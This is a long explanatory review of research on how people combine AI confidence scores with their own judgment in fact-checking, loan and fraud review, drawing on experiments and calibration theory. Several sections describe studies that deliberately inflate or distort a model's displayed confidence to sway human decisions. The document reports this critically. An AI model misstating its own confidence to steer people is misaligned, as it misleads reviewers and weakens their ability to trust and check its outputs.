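The curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity. People did better than the model on statements with scores between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse on the rest. On these figures, the best policy is for the model to decide statements outside that range and for people to decide those within it while seeing the score.

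Unlike a band that simply collects the scores closest to 0.5, this one ends where actual reviewers stop adding anything.

### The five policies

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested five policies in a second round. They registered the policies and the thresholds for each in August 2024, before the round began. A new group of 2,000 people then judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

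| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides outside 0.33–0.69 | Exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% ± 0.4 |
| Model decides outside 0.40–0.67 | "57%" for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% ± 0.2 |
| People decide everything | Exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% ± 0.8 |
| People decide everything | One of three numbers: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% ± 0.8 |
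| People decide everything | "65%" for every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% ± 0.8 |

The margins are about two standard errors. For statements the model decided, the researchers calculated its accuracy from the scores, which is why the first two margins are so small.

When confident cases were automated, showing the score raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Judging from the p-value, the true effect is somewhere between a loss of about 0.3 points and a gain of about 0.7. When people had to decide every case, showing the score raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, far more than chance would explain.

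The 0.2-point gain is an average over all statements, and people decided fewer than half of them. A true gain of 0.7 points overall would therefore mean perhaps 1.5 to 2 points on the statements people decided. That might matter to a bank or a hospital, so the experiment doesn't quite show that showing the score is unimportant in a review queue.

The first two policies also differ in their bands. At a score of 0.35, people who see the score are right slightly more than 65% of the time, so they should be asked, but people who know only the band's average are right about 64% of the time, so the model should decide. The narrower band also saved work. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, people spent 16 seconds per statement when the scores were hidden and 20 when they were visible. A designer who showed the scores could save much of the extra time by narrowing the band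 in the same way, probably with little loss of accuracy.

### Why the score added so little in the band

Showing the scores gained little partly because V is fairly flat in the middle of the band. V is less flat towards the edges, but there automation works as well as showing the scores. For example, with equal numbers of statements scored 0.33 and 0.69, people who see the scores get about 68% right, and people who know only the average of 0.51 get about 62%. Letting the model decide these statements gains the same 6 points as showing the scores, because the model is also right on 68% of them.

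The policies in which people decided everything allow a cleaner comparison, on the same ranges of scores. Some judgments came from people who knew only that 65% of all statements were true, and others from people who saw the average for the statement's own range.

| Range of scores | People knew only the overall average | People knew the average for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 61% | 73% |
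| 0.40 to 0.67 | 64% | about 64% |
| 0.68 and above | 74% | 78% |

Nearly all the benefit of showing the score came from cases with scores outside the band. A review queue would not contain those cases if the model had already decided the confident ones.

The three-number display did as well as the exact score: it came out 0.2 points ahead, a difference well within chance. Three numbers are enough here because three straight lines fit the curve closely, and blurring the score along a straight line does no harm. An even coarser display can be best when people know nothing the model doesn't. In one such experiment, with loan officers, a yes or no worked better than the full score.

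### Hiding the score but giving the average

People who could not see individual scores still learned something from the model. Under the automated policy, they knew that 57% of the statements left to them were true, so they also knew that these were doubtful cases. Blind review can give reviewers less information than this, as it does at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions.

Knowing the average for their queue matters little when it is close to what reviewers would have assumed, as the middle row of the table suggests. It matters more when the system automates in only one direction, for example by approving payments but never declining them. Agarwal and colleagues considered a case where the model marks statements as true if they score above 0.58 and leaves the rest to people. They predict that people would be right on 61.2% of the remaining statements if they assumed the usual 65%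 were true, and on 65.3% if they knew the real average for their queue. They didn't test this policy, but the 12-point gain in the top row of the table makes the prediction plausible.

So a designer who decides to hide scores should consider telling reviewers how often the answer is yes in their queue. This takes little effort and can't bias them towards the model's error on a particular case.

### Where the predictions missed

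Two of the five predictions were off by more than chance would easily explain. People who saw every exact score did 1.2 points worse in the second round than in the first. They also worked faster, perhaps because they had more statements to get through. This difference is unrelated to the assumption about probabilities.

The other miss was for people who saw only "65%", who did 1.6 points better than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the model was confident were also slightly easier for people, even when they couldn't see its confidence. That overlap is a mild form of the shared evidence that breaks the assumption. It was too weak to affect the ranking of the policies here, but a designer would need to measure it before relying on this method.

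### Too much faith in one's own evidence

Participants lost accuracy because they overrode confident scores too often, whereas raters in the DeepMind study followed the model's full output too readily. Moehring told Krass that people sometimes rejected even a score that meant a 95% chance that a statement was true. They might have underestimated how reliable the model was or overestimated how reliable their own evidence was. V can't distinguish these explanations, because either one would lower accuracy at confident scores.

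The probabilities people reported favour the second. Participants in the first round were wrong 29% of the time when they were certain that a statement was false, and 16% of the time when they were certain that it was true.

To measure the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues used the judgments made without scores to work out how informative people's own evidence was. They then estimated how people combined that evidence with the scores they saw. Accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had not been overconfident in their own evidence, but by only 0.1 points if they had not neglected the model. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

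In the version of the odds formula with exponents, where 1 is the correct weight, participants gave the model a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Suppose somebody starts with even odds, finds evidence of 2 to 1 that a statement is false, and sees a score worth 4 to 1 that it is true. She should put the odds at 2 to 1 that it is true. With these weights, each piece of evidence counts as about 3 to 1, so she is left undecided.

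The radiologists had given their own evidence roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Nobody has tested this directly. The estimates for the fact-checkers also come from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, in which they assumed that everybody combines evidence in the same way.

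The researchers calculated what would happen if the system exaggerated its scores to make people respond to them more. It would display every score of 0.75 or more as 1 and every score of 0.32 or less as 0, with smaller distortions in between. If people believed the displayed scores, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the scores meant, it would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered scores, because the exaggeration had removed information.

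### Less effort, mostly on confident scores

Showing scores also made people work a little less. When they decided every statement themselves, they spent 44.6 seconds per statement with exact scores and 48.3 without. They reported using outside sources on 63% of statements with scores and 69% without.

Most of the reduction in time came from confident scores. A score above 0.75 cut the time by 7 seconds, while one between 0.25 and 0.75 cut it by 1 second, which could be due to chance. So in a review band around 0.5, there was little sign that the score made people lazy.

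The lost effort also did little damage. The researchers estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by 0.1 points overall, which they can't distinguish from zero. For scores below 0.25, the estimate was 2.7 points, with a wide margin of error. The fact-checkers' mild response may not be typical, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters reduced their effort by nearly 40% when they had a more precise AI. Payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback may have kept the fact-checkers alert.

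### Combining judgments by formula

A system could also collect a person's probability and use a formula to make the decision. Agarwal and colleagues fitted such a formula to the participants' stated probabilities and the model's scores. The formula was right on 75.3% of statements, while the same people, deciding for themselves with the score visible, were right on 73.3% over the two rounds. The gap implies that at least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the evidence badly.

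The formula was only 0.4 points better than the simpler policy of automating confident cases and showing people the score on the rest, and that difference could be due to chance. The formula's answer mostly matched the model's when the model was confident and the person's when it wasn't, which is roughly what the simpler policy does.

Participants had already seen the score when they stated these probabilities, so the calculation doesn't test whether a formula would do better with blind judgments. The radiology data offer some evidence on this, because Agarwal and colleagues combined the AI's predictions with the probabilities of radiologists who had not seen them. They measured performance by the chance of ranking a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who doesn't. The AI alone scored 0.85. The combination scored 0.88, which was better than 86% of the radiologists. Showing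 radiologists the predictions had produced no average gain, so a formula may be most useful where people and the model share a lot of evidence.

### A better model leaves less for people to add

If V describes people rather than a particular AI, it can also predict how they would work with a newer model. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements with web search on, and combined its scores with the 2024 curve.

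| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Model decides confident cases, people see the score on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add only 0.4 points to accuracy before rounding, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. Most of those statements would have scores near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the model. Requiring a person to decide every statement would now lower accuracy by more than 3 points, even with the scores shown.

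Even the 0.4 may be too high. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants who searched the web could find evidence that it lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol can read the same pages, so it would share much more evidence with participants, and the 2024 curve may no longer apply. The database also contains errors. When the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, 12 were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label, which suggests that the model was right considerably more often than 86.4% of the time.

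## How the displayed confidence changes decisions

A designer who shows reviewers the model's confidence still has to choose which number to show. Experimenters have tried at least three options. The laptop payment, which scored 0.55, could appear with a confidence of 55%, an exaggerated 77%, or a figure that depends on what the analyst already thinks of the order.

### Following the model at the right times

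*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test in which 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a first prediction, participants saw the AI's output and chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw a calibrated confidence figure, stated as how many times out of ten the model would be right about similar people. The researchers took equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of model confidence from 50% to 100%, so uncertain cases were more common than usual.

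When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who could see the figure switched to the AI's answer much more often than people who couldn't. Between 50% and 80%, seeing the figure made little difference, although people seemed slightly less willing to follow the AI when its confidence was below 60%.

Displaying the AI's confidence did not improve final accuracy. The AI was right 75% of the time and people working alone 65%. People were less accurate than the AI even on its least certain cases, where a calibrated model is right only about 55% of the time, so they gained nothing by rejecting its answers to those cases. On its most confident cases, they usually agreed with it already. The displayed confidence changed behaviour mainly on cases that a system with a review band would have decided without a reviewer. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could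 have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

Other cues can affect decisions more than the displayed confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

People's confidence in themselves matters too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was at the lowest of five levels and 35.9% when it was at the highest. A reviewer who weighs their own confidence against the model's needs the two to be compatible, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

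### When a higher score means a lower risk

Suppose an analyst sorts 200 payments into those that look fine and those that look suspicious before seeing any scores. Half the payments have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.6.

| Analyst's first impression | Fraudulent at a score of 0.4 | Fraudulent at a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fine | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Looks suspicious | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
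| All payments | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated. The analyst is also good at her job, since 72% of the payments she finds suspicious are fraudulent, compared with 28% of the others. But in each of the first two rows, the payments with the higher score are less often fraudulent.

An analyst who can see the reasons for a score can compare them with what she knows about the case. For example, the model may have given a payment 0.6 because of a new delivery address, when she has read an email in which the customer explains the move. If a payment scored 0.4 still looks suspicious to her, she has probably found information the model didn't have.

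If a missed fraud again costs three times as much as a lost sale, she should decline any payment with more than a 25% chance of fraud. She should therefore decline all the suspicious payments. Among those that look fine, she should decline the ones scored 0.4 and approve the ones scored 0.6, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Counting a lost sale as 1 and a missed fraud as 3, this costs 68. Ignoring the scores and declining everything costs 72. Using the scores in the natural way, approving at 0.4 and declining at 0.6, costs 88, so if she would use them that way, she would do better not to see them.

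In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that there are infinitely many situations in which a reviewer who treats a higher score as a stronger reason to say yes cannot make the best decisions. This is true even though, in these situations, the model is calibrated and the reviewer's own confidence rises with the true chance of a yes.

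A model's confidence is called human-aligned if the chance of a yes never falls when the model's score rises, the reviewer's own confidence rises, or both do. The largest violation measures how far a model is from meeting this condition. In the table, it is 10 percentage points.

The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. Once the analyst had marked a payment as fine, the screen would show 30% instead of 0.4 and 20% instead of 0.6. She could then apply her 25% rule and get the best result. The system would need her first impression before displaying anything, and enough past cases with known outcomes at each level of her confidence.

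### A card game with an aligned and a misaligned AI

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), by the same researchers, tests whether alignment affects real decisions. Of the 703 people recruited, about 400 took part in the comparison and the rest supplied data for recalibration. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were. The player then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could revise both the guess and the stated confidence.

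Three of the four groups had the same calibrated AI, and the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. One group saw a random sample, another saw a sample that leaned away from the AI's estimate, and the third saw one that leaned towards it. The largest violations of alignment were 6, 10 and 20 percentage points respectively.

Among players who first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct their guess than those in the worst-aligned group. But the cards players saw may explain much of this difference. If a player's cards lean towards the AI's estimate, then when the cards are misleading, the AI will often be wrong in the same direction and can't correct the mistake.

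The fourth group's results are more useful to designers. Its cards were chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the AI's figures were recalibrated for the player's own confidence. Recalibration cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12 and made players about 2 points more likely to finish with the better guess. The evidence for this gain was strong when the player's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. These averages combine piles on which the AI was nearly certain with piles that were close to even, so the benefit in a review band could be larger or smaller.

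### Exaggerating the confidence

If people underuse a good model, a designer could make its advice look stronger. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* on four tasks, including naming the period of a painting and spotting sarcasm. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. Participants first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

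They did underuse it. On the paintings, advice raised their accuracy from 63.7% to 75.5%, when copying it would have given about 90%. The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, and used it to choose a new confidence display. They kept the recommended answer the same and changed the odds that it was right:

displayed odds = e^β × (original odds)^α

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is unchanged. A larger β raises it for all advice, including advice that is close to a guess. The best β was large, apparently because people ignored advice below a certain confidence.

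The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated figures. Accuracy rose more with the exaggerated figures on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the four tasks, the advantage was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for photographs of cities. The combined British and American results were unlikely to be due to chance.

Exaggerating the model's confidence makes people switch to its answer more often. By the rule from the wildlife experiment, this helps when the model is more accurate than they are. The advice was more accurate than people by 26 points on paintings and 17 on cities, but by only 5 to 8 on the other two tasks, where exaggeration helped less. On escalated cases the model is often less accurate than people, as with the Serengeti pictures, and exaggeration then does harm.

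The formula also exaggerates confidence most when the model's confidence is lowest. With α and β both set to 1 for illustration, a confidence of 90% becomes 96%, and one of 51% becomes 74%. Reviewers would see fraud risks of 26% and 74% for two payments scored 0.49 and 0.51, even though those scores are nearly the same.

Misstating the model's confidence also causes trouble when one kind of error is worse than another. An analyst who declines payments with a fraud risk above 25% should decline one with a 30% risk, but the same settings would display that risk as 14%, and she would approve it. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its users and say that their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use.

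*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People tend to treat a high probability as lower than it is, so the correction raises the probability they see. In one of the paper's two experiments, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts alone didn't make decisions follow them closely. The correlation between decisions and forecasts was highest when the researchers calibrated the forecasts and then applied the correction, although people's stated trust in the system was no different.

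A stronger correlation helps only if people have no better information of their own, and in the rain experiment they had none. The correction could also change decisions in a review band. With the setting that Nizri and colleagues used, a 60% chance would appear as about 71% and a 50% chance as about 56%, so an evenly balanced payment would look like one to decline.

In another experiment, people benefited less from an AI's advice when it overstated its confidence. For *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

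| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People in the overconfident group adopted more advice but gained less from it, because more of the advice they adopted was wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues had fitted their exaggeration to how people responded, and the advice in their study was more accurate, at 78% to 90%. Either difference might explain why the results conflict. A shop could not assume that its analysts would benefit from inflated confidence figures.

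### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A confidence figure helps people decide which answers to accept only if it tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 66% of the time and attaches "66%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figure is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

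In one experiment, 110 people watched moving dots and said which of four colours was the most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They learned the correct colour after every trial. Each person worked with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
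| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People did just as well with an AI that was right only 55% of the time if its confidence separated the two almost perfectly, because they could use its good answers and rely on their own judgment for the rest. This advantage disappears when people are only guessing, because their own judgment is then no help and they should always follow the more accurate AI.

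Every animation had the same numbers of dots, so low AI confidence did not indicate an unusually difficult question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, low confidence did indicate a harder question, and people could contribute little of their own in those cases.

Separation is also necessarily weak in a narrow review band, because the system selects cases with similar confidence. The next table shows the best separation possible from a calibrated model's confidence if its scores are spread evenly over the range.

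| Scores sent to people | Model's accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (everything) | 75% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 55% | 0.53 |

In the narrowest band, confidence is only slightly better than chance at showing which answers are right. Even with a separation of 0.76, people in the dots experiment did just 2 points better than those whose AI's confidence carried no information. Recalibrating or exaggerating the scores can't fix this, because both leave the cases in the same order of confidence. A second source of confidence might help if it uses information the score leaves out. Confidence is more useful for random cases and appeals, whose scores vary more.

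### Learning to correct the figure

Reviewers who use the same model every day might learn what its confidence means. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 trials. Participants watched moving dots for a second, saw an AI's answer and confidence, said whether the AI was right, and immediately found out if it was. The numbers of dots were equal, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

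The AI was right half the time. In one version, it was probably right above 50% confidence and probably wrong below it. That threshold was 75% in an overconfident version and 25% in an underconfident one. In a fourth version, the AI was right more often when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Correct in the first 10 trials | Correct in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
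| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 trials to correct for displayed confidence that was simply too high or too low. When the confidence was reversed, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The payments table contains the same kind of reversed pattern, but it appears only after the analyst has sorted the payments by her first impression, so it would presumably be even harder to notice.

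Alignment may also help reviewers learn faster. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how quickly a decision-maker can learn with and without it. Suppose a reviewer has four levels of confidence and sees scores in steps of 10% from 0 to 100%. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right decision for each of the 44 combinations of confidence and score, whereas with it she needs only four cut-off scores, one for each level of her confidence.

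Let H be the number of the reviewer's confidence levels, B the number of possible scores and T the number of cases. In the worst case, the total loss from her mistakes while learning grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, she can keep this loss from growing faster than √(H × T × log T), however many scores there are. Data from two earlier experiments suggested that assuming alignment can speed up learning even when alignment is only approximate.

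Most reviewers have a harder task than the people watching dots. A fraud analyst may wait weeks to hear that a payment was fraudulent, and may never find out about those she declined. The signal in the dots experiment was also clear, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In a review band the differences are small. If a model shows 60% confidence on cases it gets right only half the time, an analyst would need roughly 100 known outcomes to notice, because the margin of error is still about 10 points after that many cases.

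New reviewers may also trust uncertain answers too much at first. Li and Steyvers estimated that, before any feedback, people treated 50% confidence as about a 65% chance of being right.

In the experiment with city photographs, which gave no such feedback, only 26% of people with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident one recognised that its confidence was wrong. Li and colleagues then told another 126 people whether their AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but they lost trust in its answers and rejected more of the good ones, so their final accuracy was no better. Correcting the confidence figure before displaying it would have been simpler.

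If reviewers do learn to correct an exaggerated figure, the exaggeration stops working, as Agarwal and colleagues calculated for the Wikipedia statements.

### Effects on reviewers' own confidence

The displayed figure can also change how sure reviewers are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people judge incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. The shift was smaller when they learned the right answer after each case.

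In a narrow review band, every confidence figure is low. An analyst who sees figures between 50% and 60% all day might come to doubt their own sound judgments, although nobody seems to have tested this. The effect would matter most where a system asks reviewers for their confidence and uses it to combine their answers with the model's.

The same drift can be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells were cancerous, first practising with a model that was right about 94% of the time and then working without it. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the model's answers.

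Only the group that had seen the cautious figures became better calibrated. All the novices were far too confident at the start, and the cautious figures were closer to the confidence their skill justified. This group seems to have learned to be less certain in general rather than to recognise which cells were difficult, and its accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. The test took place in the same session, so the effect may not last. The paper says its result does not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and it recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any figure altered for teaching.

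## Loan officers and fraud analysts: a full score, a yes or no, or neither

Coarsening a model's score leaves out detail but, unlike exaggerating the model's confidence, doesn't misstate what the model found. American mortgage lenders already work with coarsened scores. The automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "approve/eligible", "refer" and "ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether loan professionals decide better with a yes or no than with the full score.

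### How leaving out detail can improve decisions

Suppose a loan officer reviews two equally large groups of applicants. A calibrated model gives one group a 55% chance of repaying and the other a 95% chance. The officer dislikes something in every application, such as a short time in the current job, and treats it as 3-to-2 evidence against repayment. But the model has already accounted for these details, so she should ignore her doubts and approve everyone.

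| What she sees | Odds of repayment from the score | Odds after her doubts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.81 | Deny |
| 95% | 19 | 12.7 | Approve |
| "Above 50%" | 3 | 2 | Approve |

When the loan officer sees exact scores, she denies the first group and is right in 45% of those cases. She approves the second group and is right in 95%, so she is right 70% of the time overall. The message "above 50%" covers both groups, and 75% of these applicants repay. Those 3 to 1 odds are enough to overcome her doubts, so she approves everyone and is right 75% of the time.

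The same message can backfire if her doubts are stronger. If she treats them as 4-to-1 evidence against an applicant, she still approves applicants when she sees 95%, but she denies everyone when she sees only "above 50%". She is then right 25% of the time, compared with 70% if she had seen the exact scores.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that showing the full score is always best for a reviewer who combines the evidence correctly. For a biased reviewer, some two-way split of the scores does better if the designer knows the reviewer's own impression of each case and higher scores never make the reviewer less willing to approve.

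Designers rarely know that impression. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest splitting the scores where someone who had only the score would switch from denying to approving. This is 50% if both errors cost the same, and 75% if a bad loan costs three times as much as a lost good one. Moving the threshold changes which applicants get a yes and how persuasive a yes is. The suggested threshold is close to the best one if small shifts hardly affect which reviewers follow the message and those who follow it have seen fairly typical applications.

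### The loan experiment

In late 2024, 149 American loan specialists, averaging 12 years of experience, judged real past applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They saw eight facts about each applicant, including income, time in the current job and three credit scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong had trained a model on Home Credit's records of about 300,000 applicants. Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

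| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact score | 69.8% |
| Application and "above 30%" or "below 30%" | 68.8% |
| Application and "above 50%" or "below 50%" | 73.8% |
| Application and "above 70%" or "below 70%" | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time. The 50% threshold raised accuracy by 4 points over the exact score and by 6 points over no AI, and both gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The 30% and 70% thresholds did no better than the exact score. "Above 30%" covers the great majority of applicants, including some the specialists should have denied, and "below 70%" includes some they should have approved.

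The 4-point gain is less certain than the 6-point one. After adjusting for the different applications specialists saw with each display, the gain over the exact score is 2.9 points. Among the two thirds of participants who came through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed, it falls to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. A larger sample would have helped, but the researchers halved their planned sample of 300 people before they began, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists describe their experiments in advance.

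Much like the officer in the example, the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, although it added nothing to the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that, with the 50% threshold, a typical specialist followed the message whenever they themselves put the chance of repayment between about 40% and 90%.

The yes or no helped most with applicants the model was unsure about.

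| Model's score | Application only | Exact score | "Above 50%" or "below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34 to 66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67 to 100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

In the middle row, reviewers did 3 points worse with the exact score than with no score. Each figure in that row comes from roughly 500 decisions, so this difference could be due to chance, though it resembles the drop in the radiologists' performance when they saw uncertain scores. The 8-point gap between the exact score and the yes or no is less likely to be due to chance.

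Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% threshold, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score. This saving is useful for a department that handles thousands of applications.

At the end, the specialists chose a display for two more decisions. Of these, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes or no at a threshold they could set themselves, and 35 chose no AI. Among those who had earned the most with a yes-or-no display, only 31% chose a yes or no, while 50% chose the exact score. They may not have known which display worked best for them, but ten decisions per display are also too few to tell. Many who chose a yes or no set the threshold above 50%.

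The same threshold may not suit every specialist. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the results to predict the best threshold for each specialist, and estimated that using these individual thresholds would add another 2.5 points on average. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test this prediction.

### When the reviewer knows something the model doesn't

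The specialists had no useful information to add, because the model had already used every fact on their screens and many others. Copying its answer every time would have been right 82% of the time, about 8 points more often than the specialists were with the best display. So the experiment shows how to get better decisions from people who have nothing to add but must decide anyway. Lenders employ such people, partly because they fear lawsuits over decisions that only a machine can explain.

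Organisations often escalate a case for the opposite reason, that a person may find out something the model couldn't. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small-business lending, notes that many lenders still rely on loan officers, particularly when "soft" information about a borrower matters, such as impressions from a meeting. Figures from the World Economic Forum (2014) compare loan officers with an algorithm that used only hard data on about 32,000 borrowers. The average officer added three times their own pay in annual profit. Today's models have more data, so the gap may have narrowed.

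More recent evidence suggests that loan officers can improve on a model's advice. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

A reviewer with information of her own can make worse decisions with a yes or no than with the exact score. Suppose the loan officer in the example now phones each applicant's employer, and the call points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the score. If she sees the exact scores, she should follow the call for applicants at 55% and the score for those at 95%. She is then right 70% and 95% of the time, or 82.5% on average. If she sees only "above 50%", the 3 to 1 odds in favor of approval outweigh the 7 to 3 odds against it from a bad call, so she approves everyone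 and is right 75% of the time.

The message that gained 5 points for an officer who double counted therefore loses 7.5 points for this officer. Dreyfuss and Hoong said in July 2025 that they were running experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview the AI can't see. Until such results are available, their finding only weakly supports giving a yes or no to reviewers who make phone calls or look up records.

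### A yes or no inside a review band

A yes or no may not help as much in a review queue, even though it helped most with scores from 34 to 66, because that improvement probably depended on applicants outside this range. "Above 50%" was persuasive because it also covered people with scores of 80 or 95. In a queue that contains only scores from 0.4 to 0.6, "above 50%" means between 50% and 60%. If the average is 55%, the odds are 1.22 to 1, too weak to overcome the first loan officer's doubts of 3 to 2. She would deny the application, just as she would if she saw 55%.

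This assumes she knows which scores reach her. If she doesn't, she may think some of her yeses are near certainties and follow the message too readily. The display would then affect her much as an exaggerated confidence figure would, even though every word of it is true.

The model in the loan experiment was also unusually good on doubtful applicants. Dreyfuss and Hoong don't give its accuracy for scores from 34 to 66, but its overall accuracy of 82% implies that it was right on roughly 70% of them. A calibrated model would be right at most 66% of the time in that range. The scores were evidently not well calibrated, because no applicant in the lowest group repaid. Unaided specialists were right 61% of the time, so anything that moved them towards the model's answer was likely to help. In a band from 0.4 to 0.6, a calibrated model is right only about 55% of the time, so moving reviewers towards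 its answer could easily do harm.

A threshold in the middle of the band exaggerates small differences, as inflated confidence figures do. The analyst would see opposite yes-or-no answers for payments scored 0.49 and 0.51.

A different way of grouping the scores may suit a review queue better. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a person who can either act on a model's advice at once or spend effort on a closer look. In that setting, the advice should prompt a closer look when one is worthwhile, and it can be best to send the same message for cases on both sides of the yes-or-no cutoff. A deferral notice does this, since payments scored 0.49 and 0.51 would both carry it.

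### Fraud analysts with and without the score

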